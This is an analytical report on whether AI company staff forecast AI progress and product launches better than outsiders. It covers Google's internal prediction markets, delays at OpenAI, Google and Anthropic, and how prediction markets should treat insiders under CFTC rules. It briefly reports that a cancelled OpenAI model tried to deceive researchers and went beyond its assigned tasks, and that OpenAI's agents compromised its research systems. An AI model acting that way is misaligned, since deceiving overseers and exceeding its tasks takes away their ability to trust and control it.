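Even with scores by employer, a handful of resolved questions wouldn't be enough to show which group forecasts better. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so a forecaster can be right or wrong about many of them for the same reason. Suppose staff give a 40% chance, and outsiders 20%, to ten results that all depend on one technical advance. If the advance comes, the Brier score on each question (lower is better) is 0.36 for staff and 0.64 for outsiders. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.04. Either way, one group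 scores better on all ten questions, but together they amount to a single test. The same applies to the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, which all reflect how quickly language models improved.

### Why staff might expect faster progress

Company leaders clearly expect faster progress than other experts, but the published figures don't establish that ordinary staff do. If staff do too, they might have better information, have chosen the job because they already believed in fast progress, or want others to believe in it. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews five kinds of forecasters and concludes that each has different weaknesses and that none seems especially reliable.

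AI company employees are most likely to have better information than other panelists when forecasting a few months ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 three weeks after Wave 4 opened, and until then an OpenAI employee on the panel could have known how well the model wrote code while other panelists were guessing. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that any model had completed with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, 18 minutes longer than that result. Anthropic staff who had used the model might have guessed long before METR published that the record was about to double.

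This advantage should shrink as forecasts look further ahead. Nobody at Anthropic has seen the models of 2035, so if its staff have just as large an advantage over other forecasters on questions about that year, something other than early access to models is probably responsible.

Self-selection can explain a gap between forecasts over any time horizon. People who think AI will transform the world have more reason to work on it, and those who think it is overhyped may go elsewhere. In Karger and colleagues' study, AI experts expected larger effects on growth even with capabilities held fixed, which fits this explanation if company staff partly account for those forecasts. The optimism of climate specialists in 2022 also fits it.

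Invited experts also choose whether to join the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about powerful AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these respondents less weight didn't meaningfully change the overall forecasts, but reweighting can't correct for differences in belief that the institute didn't measure.

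The desire to be believed explains company leaders' public claims better than it explains anonymous panelists' answers. But founders are also especially self-selected, since few people start an AI company if they expect AI to disappoint. They could therefore sincerely predict faster progress than will occur.

Forecasters don't always predict what suits their own interests, either. In Wave 5, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. The institute described superforecasters as the most bullish group on this question. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, has its own interest in the answer and disputes that summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

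For short-range forecasts about models, better information is the most likely reason for any gap. For forecasts about the 2030s and beyond, self-selection seems more likely, mainly because staff have little private information about that period.

The institute could test this by scoring employees' forecasts about their own company's models separately from their forecasts about rivals' models. If OpenAI engineers forecast OpenAI's results much better than Google's, they probably have useful information. If they are equally optimistic about both companies and no more accurate than outsiders, information doesn't explain their optimism.

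LEAP surveys the same panelists for at least three years, so those who change jobs would provide another test. An economist who had always expected fast progress before joining a lab is an example of self-selection. If the economist starts predicting faster progress only after the move, the cause could be new information or a new financial interest. Panelists who leave a lab but keep their shares would help separate these two causes, because they lose access to unreleased models while their financial interest stays the same. LEAP could also ask panelists about their shareholdings. If financial interest affects forecasts, then among people on the same team, who know roughly the same things, those with more to gain should predict faster progress.

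LEAP probably has too few lab staff for any of these tests. Perhaps two or three of the 20 will change employers in a given year. Even a simple comparison of forecasts would need about 100 staff from the leading companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points on the work-hours question.

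## How well employees forecast their own company's deadlines

LEAP has too few lab staff to show how well they forecast, but other companies have had hundreds of employees bet on their own employer's plans. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. (The journal version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls Koch only "Firm X".)

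Google's market is the closest of the three to a test of lab staff, because it covered deadlines. From April 2005 to September 2007, any employee could bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as adding chat to Gmail by the end of the quarter. The 1,465 people who traded used an artificial currency that turned into raffle tickets every quarter, with a prize budget of $10,000, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Hardly anyone would delay a product to win a bet with prizes that small. But the prices appeared on Google's internal home page, so employees had some reason to want a high price on their own project.

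Ford asked selected staff to forecast weekly car sales and which new features focus groups would like. Koch invited 58 people to forecast mainly events outside the company, such as commodity prices and elections.

### Good on sales, too hopeful on deadlines

At all three companies, the market was more accurate than the experts. At Ford, its mean squared error was 26% lower than the official sales forecaster's, but with only 78 forecasts to compare, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google, the market's error on demand for products was 27% lower than the experts', which is very unlikely to be luck. But these experts, usually product managers, had put less work into their forecasts than Ford's forecaster had. They only divided the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz took the middle of those ranges as the forecast.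 At Koch, the market's advantage was 8% to 9%.

None of these comparisons covers deadlines, so for those Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the price of each trade with what the share eventually paid. The table shows how much Google's employees overpriced the best outcome for the company when they priced it as if all the possible outcomes were equally likely.

| Subject | Markets | Error in the price of the best outcome |
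|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 points too high |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 points too high (could be chance) |
| Demand for products | 51 | 4 points too high (could be chance) |
| News from outside Google | 42 | 11 points too low |

A share that cost 50 cents and paid a dollar if a project finished on time was worth about 26 cents. With only 38 markets, the true error could be from about 11 to 37 percentage points, but employees were almost certainly too optimistic.

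Google's employees were most optimistic about work that the company's own staff had to finish. On outside news, such as what a rival would launch, they expected worse results for Google than occurred.

### Who was too optimistic

Newly hired employees bet more optimistically than long-serving ones, especially on deadlines and demand. Most of the new hires had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest they hadn't yet learned that deadlines at Google were goals rather than forecasts. Google officially advised setting goals that teams would meet 65% of the time.

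Friends of a project's team members were also more optimistic than other traders. The team members seemed more optimistic too, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Together, the two groups made about 10% of the trades and broke even on average. Programmers across the company earned higher returns than other employees. If AI companies are similar, an engineer on another team may be a better person to ask about a launch than someone working on it.

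Across all subjects, the market overpriced good outcomes by about 21 points at the start of the study, but this optimism had essentially disappeared by the end. Traders who had done well in the past tended to bet against good outcomes, and those who had done badly were more likely to quit. Within a single market, however, the bias grew from none in the first few trades to 16 points by the second hundred. (Only the busiest markets had that many trades, so the two figures come from somewhat different sets of markets.) A deadline forecast therefore didn't become more trustworthy just because more colleagues had bet on it.

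Employees may have bet on their own projects to impress managers, or because they were sincerely optimistic. Two findings favour sincere optimism. The bias had gone by 2007, even though managers were still watching. And after Google's shares rose by 2% in a day, the prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than usual, but the effect vanished within another day. A lasting improvement in a project's prospects wouldn't vanish so quickly, so a passing good mood is the likelier cause. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think strategic betting probably also played some part.

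### Whether AI companies do this now

Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, which cites a December 2025 report in The Information. Google abandoned an earlier market in 2011 and started a new one, Gleangen, in 2020. Gleangen received over 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees in its first year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that the new market attracted plenty of forecasts, but its organisers found it hard to make them useful to decision-makers.

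It is unclear whether either market is still running. Most of Google's questions are confidential, and neither company seems to have published how well its staff forecast AI model launches.

Even an active internal prediction market might leave out the launches that matter most to outsiders. Google chose not to run markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because an accurate price would have been inside information. A market on the launch of a flagship AI model would probably raise the same concern today. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project.

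Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior manager for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. An executive read the forecast, got a laugh from staff by claiming to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and changed the plan. The employees had been right until the executive acted on their forecast, after which Google filled the post that same quarter.

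### OpenAI's research intern

Outsiders can't see these internal markets, but companies also announce dates publicly. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave deadlines of September 2026 for an automated AI "research intern" and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher.

Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI's 2026 date for an AI research intern was a goal or a prediction. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, said the company was aiming for it. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" it, and The Information called the date a "very specific prediction".

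All three descriptions are reasonable, because a target is both a forecast and a plan. The forecast is incomplete without a probability. If OpenAI sets goals the way Google did, aiming to meet 65% of them, someone who treats every target as nearly certain will be wrong about a third of the time, even if nobody at the company has exaggerated. The plan also changes the odds of success, because OpenAI can move staff and computing power to a goal it has announced, would be embarrassed to miss the date, and can decide which system counts as meeting the goal.

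On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

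Much of the evidence measures how heavily researchers use AI, not how good it is. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. The success rates, which are more informative, generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. But a forecast question that required the system to finish such tasks alone might well have resolved to no.

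The date is also ambiguous. OpenAI's announcement on 6 September was late if "by September" means before the month begins, but more than three weeks early if it means by the end of the month. A prediction market's rules would have to specify in advance which meaning applies and who judges the result.

OpenAI staff seem to have believed in the target. Before the deadline, The Information reported that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. Anyone who read that could have raised their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would declare success, even without inside information.

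One success is weak evidence of how reliable OpenAI's targets are. A company that meets 95% of its targets is only about one and a half times as likely to meet a given target as one that meets 65% (0.95 ÷ 0.65). The evidence is weaker still when the company itself judges whether it succeeded. The March 2028 target will be a better test if someone outside OpenAI defines beforehand what an automated researcher must do.

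### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Employees who know a planned launch date can still be wrong about whether the launch will happen. OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

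An employee who had seen October on the launch calendar might have put the chance of a release that month at 90%. When the model wasn't released in October, that forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.81, worse than the 0.25 of an outsider who had never heard of the model and guessed 50%. The useful information was the test results, which a safety tester may have known, and how strictly managers would judge them, which perhaps only a few executives knew.

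Outsiders had little chance of foreseeing the cancellation. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the news. Anyone who extrapolated from that pace would have expected another launch soon.

The effect on a forecast also depends on whether the question names a specific model. After the announcement, a contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October would have been worth almost nothing. A contract on whether it would release any new model by the end of the year would have lost much less value, because OpenAI could still release a different one.

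### Google's late model

There is a better record of what outsiders expected before and after the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a Google model. The main dates, all in 2026, come from a shareholder's lawsuit and the blog of FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts.

| Date | Forecast or news |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promises the model for June |
| 3 June | Pichai tells investors he still expects it in June |
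| June | FutureSearch forecasts a launch around 1 July, with an 80% chance range ending on 6 August |
| 16 July | Bloomberg reports that the model is months behind schedule |
| 5 August | FutureSearch's forecaster concedes that the forecast was bad |

FutureSearch's median launch date was about 1 July, slightly later than Pichai's, so it gave Google roughly a 50% chance of missing June. If the range left equal chances on either side, the forecaster put only about 10% on a launch after 6 August. According to the forecaster's later account, Google seems to have scrapped and rebuilt the underlying model after it did badly at coding, a worse problem than even the pessimistic end of the forecast had allowed for.

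The forecaster then erred in the other direction. The same August post predicted that Gemini 4, the next generation, would launch around June 2027, with a range that began in March. Google released it on 13 October 2026, eight months before the central date, so trouble with the previous model was a poor guide to when this one would launch.

#### What the lawsuit alleges

On 2 October, a shareholder named Chris Stewart sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, along with Pichai and the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) and Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, he alleges that the company told investors to expect the model in June without disclosing that its training results were disappointing and that the launch would therefore be significantly delayed. Stewart wants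 to represent everyone who bought the shares between 19 May and 16 July. The court hadn't approved such a group when Levine (2026) described the case in *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*, and no trial has tested the allegations.

Some of the complaint is easy to check. Bot Mutiny quotes Pichai as saying "Give us until next month to get it to you" at Google's developer conference, and the model didn't come out in June. FutureSearch's account supports the claim that training went badly.

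What Pichai knew is much harder to establish. If the problems came to light after 3 June, both of his statements could have been sincere. Bloomberg's phrase "months behind schedule" may mean that the problems began earlier, because on 16 July the model was only about two weeks past the end of June. Either Google had an older internal schedule, or the reporters expected the launch to be months away still. Neither explanation shows that Pichai had seen bad results when he spoke.

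The share price is weak evidence too. Bleichmar Fonti & Auld's *GOOG, GOOGL Stock Notice* (2026), a law firm's announcement of the case, reports a 4% fall, and the firm has an interest in finding investors who lost money. By 1 July, investors could already see that the model had missed Google's June deadline, so if the Bloomberg report did cause the fall, they were reacting to the reason for the delay or its likely length.

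If the shareholder is right, people inside Google had a better forecast in early June than the one their chief executive gave investors. If Pichai was sincere, he misjudged a date less than four weeks away, much as Google's employees had done in their own market twenty years earlier. Either way, an outsider who took June as nearly certain would have been wrong.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay began before outsiders heard about it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive published Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that argued for slowing AI development and also disclosed the delay, as reported in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company had put off pretraining its next model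 (the first and usually the largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

Staff on the project must have known by late November that the run hadn't started. Outsiders had no launch date to revise, but Polymarket traders had given a 40% chance to something similar, a pause at Anthropic by the end of October. They were right to take the possibility seriously, but the delay began in November, too late for their contract. The price doesn't show whether any of them had heard about the company's plans.

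It isn't clear that this was a pause. Amodei calls it a delay, and in the same essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". StanislavKrym's title calls it a pause. Kalshi defines a pause broadly, so a holder of "yes" shares could argue that holding back a training run qualifies. A holder of "no" shares could reply that Anthropic can't pause a run it hasn't started, and that its smaller experiments continued.

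Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news. The essay contained other announcements, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Still, the contrast with Alphabet suggests that lab staff who own shares don't always gain when people expect faster progress.

### Why the field moves less than the company

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much Anthropic's six-week delay would affect AI progress more broadly. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

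The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks without stopping its other research. Lifland contrasts this with a waiting period, in which a company doesn't use a new model to improve later ones for a set time. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it did this for every new model while AI progress accelerated, the group expects that AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later, which is a larger effect than that of the single delay.

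Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same AI Futures Project model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during the wait, researchers keep using the best AI already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their result doesn't independently confirm the project's estimates, because it comes from the project's own model.

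OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 provide some evidence that work can move easily to other models when a company holds one back. In July, after its agents had compromised its research systems, the company suspended reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models further, and the computing power they used for this training fell by 59% in a week. But researchers gave more computing power to other models, which made up about 85% of the loss and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. This was one week at one company, and computing power isn't the same as progress.

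The estimate of 2 to 3 days also suits the AI Futures Project's argument, since the group wants a much longer slowdown. Amodei, who would like credit for the delay, calls six weeks "very substantial". But he compares the delay with one American company's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months, while the group estimates how much it postpones the arrival of dangerous AI anywhere. The group's figure could also prove too low if rivals copied Anthropic, as Amodei hopes they will.

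The difference greatly affects forecasts. Suppose that forecasters expect a company to release a model 30 days before a deadline, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 30 days. The chance that it meets the deadline is 84%. If the launch slips by six weeks, the chance falls to 34%. Now suppose they see a 50% chance that dangerous capabilities arrive by some date, with a standard deviation of two years. A delay of 2 to 3 days lowers that chance to about 49.9%. An Anthropic employee who heard about the postponed run in early November could have greatly improved a forecast of the company's next launch, but would have had almost no reason to change a forecast for the whole field.

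## Proposals to disclose, separate or exclude interested forecasters

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years. He would probably want the Anthropic employee who knew about the postponed training run to bet on it. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying of insiders, "You want them trading," in an April article published after Kalshi and Polymarket had tightened their rules.

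### What insiders add and what they cost

The argument for letting insiders trade is that a prediction market mainly produces a price that other people can use as a forecast, whereas a share market also raises money for companies. If a launch contract trades at 30 cents and forty people at the company know the launch is going ahead, barring all forty from trading leaves the forecast wrong until the announcement.

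Hanson (2007) argues in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that limits on insider trading may encourage people to invest in companies, but may also discourage companies from trying new ways to pool what their staff know. Google, for example, decided not to run internal markets on advertising revenue because an accurate price would have been inside information.

Other traders pay for the extra accuracy that insiders bring to prices. In a textbook model, a dealer trades shares that pay $1 if a launch happens, which outsiders think has a 50% chance. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Buyers are therefore right 55% of the time, so the dealer has to charge 55 cents a share to break even, and can pay sellers only 45 cents. If the launch is going to happen, the dealer needs about 110 trades on average to become 90% sure of it.

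| Share of traders who are insiders | Dealer's selling price | Outsider's average loss per share | Trades needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 cents | 5 cents | about 110 |
| 50% | 75 cents | 25 cents | about 4 |

With more insiders, the price becomes accurate faster and outsiders lose more. If the outsiders quit, the dealer is left trading only with people who know the answer and must charge the full dollar that the contract could pay, so the market closes. Hanson's argument therefore depends on someone continuing to lose money. Gamblers may accept losses, and a sponsor who wants the forecast could cover them, but a contract about a software release may attract neither.

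The model also assumes that insiders trade as soon as they arrive, but real insiders often wait, as the bets on OpenAI's releases showed. Competition should make them trade sooner, because if ten employees may trade on the same date, each has to buy before the other nine do. If a ban deters nine of them, the tenth can buy slowly, so a badly enforced ban could plausibly give a worse forecast than no ban. But allowing insiders to trade doesn't guarantee that they will compete. The insiders who bet on the AI extinction statement on Manifold were allowed to trade, and a few of them agreed to hold the price down.

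A price that reveals a launch date to the public also reveals it to rivals, which harms employers too, even if nobody at the company alters the launch.

### Knowing the answer and deciding it

Hanson's argument, which is about people who have information, is much weaker for people who can decide the outcome, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and its price p is also the event's true probability. Someone who is about to learn the outcome will buy the winning side. They gain 1 − p per share if the outcome is "yes", which has probability p, and p per share if it is "no", so their expected gain is 2p(1 − p) per share. Someone who can dictate the outcome buys the cheaper side and makes it win, gaining the larger of p and 1 − p per share.

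| Price of "yes" | Expected gain from knowing | Gain from deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 70 cents | 42 cents | 70 cents |
| 95 cents | 9.5 cents | 95 cents |

The better the outsiders' forecast already is, the less anyone can earn by knowing more, and the more a decider can earn by upsetting it. At 95 cents, $500 buys 10,000 "no" shares that pay $10,000 if the launch slips. (These figures ignore the effect of the purchases on the price and any personal cost of causing a delay.)

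*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* proposes that prediction markets protect informed trading, because it adds information to prices, but exclude contracts that give participants a reason to influence the outcome. The Commodity Exchange Act contains a similar idea in a definition that covers events "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". An OpenAI executive who buys shares in a contract on whether the company will announce AGI has considerable control over the outcome. In March 2026, the CFTC requested comment on whether any existing contracts fall outside that definition. It asked separately about informed traders and about events that one person or a small group controls.

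CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* argues that regulators should consider where a trader's information came from. Its example is a 21-year-old who flew from Cincinnati to San Francisco, timed national anthem rehearsals outside the Super Bowl stadium with a stopwatch, and reportedly made more than $50,000. Without the chance to profit, he would have had little reason to measure anything. An employee who reads a launch date off an internal calendar hasn't discovered anything, and the public will have the date within days anyway. By this reasoning, the profit motive does more good when it encourages research than when it encourages someone to reveal what is about to become public.

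The same person can be both an insider and an outsider, as a safety reviewer often is, which complicates any rule. Classifying questions and jobs would be more practical than permanently classifying people as insiders or outsiders.

### What the CFTC and Congress did in 2026

One of the two final rules that the CFTC adopted in late 2026 should make it easier to find employees who bet, though neither rule is aimed at lab staff.

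On 23 November the CFTC approved new reporting rules for event contracts whose buyers pay the full possible loss in advance. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reprints the announcement. The relevant clause is section 16.03(g). According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, it will require exchanges to submit daily files that give each trader's name, contact details, occupation and employer, and identify anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it.

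Exchanges have twelve months from the rule's publication to start these identity files. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, gives 29 January 2027 as the start of the wider reporting regime. The regime's earliest parts take effect 60 days after publication, so publication should fall around the end of November 2026 and the deadline for the identity files a year later.

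On 4 December the CFTC approved a second rule, on which contracts it may prohibit as contrary to the public interest. It had proposed the rule in June in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which the Congressional Research Service summarised for Congress in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The agency had earlier withdrawn a 2024 proposal that would have banned whole categories of contracts. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that the final version has two steps. The CFTC first asks whether a contract "involves" an activity listed in the statute, which it does only if an event in that activity settles the contract. If so, the agency weighs the public interest instead of banning the contract automatically.

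The listed activities are unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, plus anything similar that the CFTC adds by rule. A model release isn't on the list, though a contract on whether criminals will use a company's model to break into a bank might be covered, since it would settle on an unlawful act. For ordinary AI launches, exchanges' older duty to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" matters more. But an exchange can self-certify that a contract complies and list it one business day after filing. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of five a year from 2006 to 2020, so the CFTC can hardly study each one closely in advance.

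A day before the December rule, the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising, including on influencers who don't disclose that they are promoting a market. The proposal would require disclosure from people with a stake in what others do, but it concerns promotion of exchanges such as Kalshi, so it wouldn't cover an AI executive who talks up AGI while holding company shares.

Congress has mostly looked at other subjects, and neither of the two bills described here would stop an AI company's employee from betting on a launch. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote and sent it to the House (Project Euthyna, *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act*, 2026). The act would stop federally regulated markets from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or a person's death. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports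 that no earlier bill on the prediction market industry had cleared either chamber. So Representative Ritchie Torres's January bill, which would stop federal officials from betting on government decisions they have inside information about, had not passed by then.

The Commodity Exchange Act already forbids federal employees to trade for personal gain on non-public information from their jobs. This specific ban would cover a government scientist who tests an unreleased model, but not the engineer who built it. The engineer is subject instead to the general law on fraud, the employer's policy and the exchange's rules.

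### Seven remedies on three kinds of venue

Some of the remedies below are in force, some have been proposed, and others are inferred from evidence on how markets, platforms and panels work. The table marks the status of each.

| Remedy | Origin | Betting market | Scored platform | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer ban | In force at OpenAI, for confidential information | Strong deterrent, if the employer finds out | Useful for launches, costly for long-range questions | Would remove the staff the panel wants |
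| Exclusion by the venue | In force at Kalshi | Needs verified identities | Needs employer data | Easy, but changes little |
| Declared employer | Kalshi and the CFTC | Helps investigators after a bet | Lets readers compare groups | LEAP already does it |
| Figures with and without lab staff | Inference | A price can't be split this way | Workable with safeguards | Easiest place to start |
| Unscored participation | Inference | No real equivalent | Removes the reward for manipulation | Works for own-company questions |
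| Position limits | Commodity Exchange Act | Cut profit and information together | A cap on one group's weight (inference) | The median already limits influence |
| Questions no company controls | Adapted from *Different Markets* | Most valuable here | Valuable | Valuable, but narrows what the panel can ask |

### Bans by employers and venues

An employer can threaten a much larger loss than an exchange can, and it knows who had seen the launch date.

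OpenAI's policy names prediction markets, but a general confidentiality policy, like the one in the Google case, can also cover bets on them. Naming prediction markets mainly makes it harder for employees to claim they didn't know the rule applied, since an employee may sincerely not think of a $50 bet on a website as a misuse of company data.

Policies on inside information may not cover a tester who bets on public knowledge and later delays the launch. A flat ban on real-money bets about one's own employer would cover this case. It would also be easier to enforce, because the company would have to show only that the employee made the bet, not what they knew. The case for this broader ban is inferred from the incentives. The public would lose little from it, since an accountant with no inside information has nothing special to add to a launch market.

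Extending the same ban to Metaculus or LEAP would be a mistake, because the stakes there are small and an engineer's view of AI in 2030 reveals no launch date. A sensible employer might forbid its staff to forecast its own unreleased products on any site and allow all other forecasts.

Prediction markets also need their own rule on bets by lab employees, because an employer's ban mainly protects the employer. A company that wanted the world to think AGI was close could allow its staff to buy "yes". Under the theory behind the Google case, an employee who bets with the company's informed permission hasn't deceived it.

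Kalshi's exclusion rule bars everyone who works for the organisation that settles a contract. CFTC rules require a regulated exchange's access criteria to be impartial, transparent and applied without discrimination. A published test such as "employees of the company named in the contract" seems easier to reconcile with that requirement than a private list of people whom the exchange suspects of having inside information. Excluding employees from a regulated exchange doesn't stop them from trading on Polymarket's international site.

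Excluding lab employees from an expert panel is simple but does little to change the forecast. Even if all twenty of LEAP's panelists from the five leading companies gave higher answers than everybody else, removing them would move the unweighted median only from the 53rd percentile of the other experts' answers to the 50th. On the question of what share of US work hours AI will assist in 2030, this would change the 18% forecast by less than two percentage points. Exclusion would also prevent the institute from finding out whether lab staff forecast better than other people.

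### Declared employers and separate figures

Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* reports that the agency would collect employers' names to detect insider trading, prevent wash trading (sham trades with oneself) and monitor several exchanges at once. The last purpose could matter for lab staff. An employee who buys 1,000 shares of similar contracts on each of three exchanges would not stand out on any of them, but an investigator with the combined files could search for everyone who listed OpenAI as their employer and bet on an OpenAI launch. The proposed rule also set a threshold of 125,000 contracts for the separate reports on large traders. An employee with 10,000 shares would be far below it, so the identity file, which includes employers, would be the more useful record.

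The files, like Kalshi's own question about employers, are useful only if the answers are truthful. The 10% clause should reveal an engineer who openly pays for a friend's account, but it covers only stakes in the account, not a trader's shares in Google.

Public labels would help readers more than confidential files do, but they can also reveal inside information. If an account marked "OpenAI employee" goes to 99% on a launch this week, everyone can infer the timing. The Commodity Exchange Act also limits compulsory disclosure. Its main anti-fraud provision bars CFTC rules from requiring people to reveal non-public information that could move the price, except to stop their own statements from misleading. A rule requiring forecasters to name their employer would fit within that limit much more easily than one requiring them to disclose what they know.

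A platform could avoid publicly labeling lab staff by publishing two forecasts, one with them and one without. This is an inference from how Metaculus weights its forecasts. In the earlier example with 90 outsiders and ten employees, the published forecast was 40% without the employees and 63% with them if they had updated last. A reader with both figures can consider whether the ten employees are likely to know the answer, as they probably do for a launch next week but not for AGI in 2035.

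Small groups need protection. Suppose ten outsiders average 40% and a single employee brings the average to 45%. Anyone can work out the employee's forecast:

11 × 45 − 10 × 40 = 95.

The platform should publish separate forecasts for lab staff and other forecasters only when the lab group is large enough, say ten people. For questions about launches, it should wait until the question has resolved. It could then also publish each group's accuracy, which would begin to fill the largest gap in the evidence about lab staff.

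LEAP could report lab employees' forecasts separately now, since its organizers already know where its experts work. Metaculus would first have to ask its forecasters where they work. A betting exchange could report what share of a contract lab employees hold, but it can't subtract their trades to recover the price that would have formed without them, because other traders have already reacted to those trades.

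#### Taking away the points

Lab staff could also forecast without being scored. This proposal is also an inference, drawn from models of forecasters who can change the outcome. An unscored employee gains nothing by forecasting 0% and then delaying the milestone. On Metaculus, leaving staff out of the Peer score would also stop outsiders from losing points to someone who has seen the lab's schedule.

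Withholding scores, however, removes the reward for honesty and effort but not the employee's stake in what others believe. The employee may then have no reason to be accurate and the same reason to exaggerate. It would be better to withhold scores only on questions about the forecaster's own company and keep them on questions about rivals and the whole field. LEAP could pay its usual fee for every answer but exclude own-company questions from its accuracy prizes.

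### Smaller positions

Exchanges must already adopt position limits or accountability levels where needed to reduce the threat of manipulation. In the launch example, a cap of 1,000 shares cut the gain from a delay by 90%.

But a limit also reduces an honest insider's contribution. If 10,000 purchases raise the price from 30 to 60 cents at a steady rate, 1,000 raise it by only three cents. A reader of the price would barely notice that change, so for Hanson's purposes such a limit comes close to a ban.

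One launch can also settle many contracts. An employee might buy 1,000 shares in each of ten contracts, such as whether the model will be out by 31 March, whether the company will release any model that month, and whether the model will top a leaderboard. If a delay decides all ten and prices are similar, the employee still makes the full gain, as if holding 10,000 shares in one contract. In its March request, the CFTC asks how exchanges should combine positions across similar contracts. For AI companies, the natural answer is to combine all positions that depend on the same launch, though this works only where the exchange knows who its customers are.

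A scored platform could cap the combined weight of one company's staff. If the ten most recent forecasters hold 43% of the weight and share an employer, the platform could reduce their total to 10%. That would restore most of the protection that recency weighting removes, but it would also discard most of what they know when they are right.

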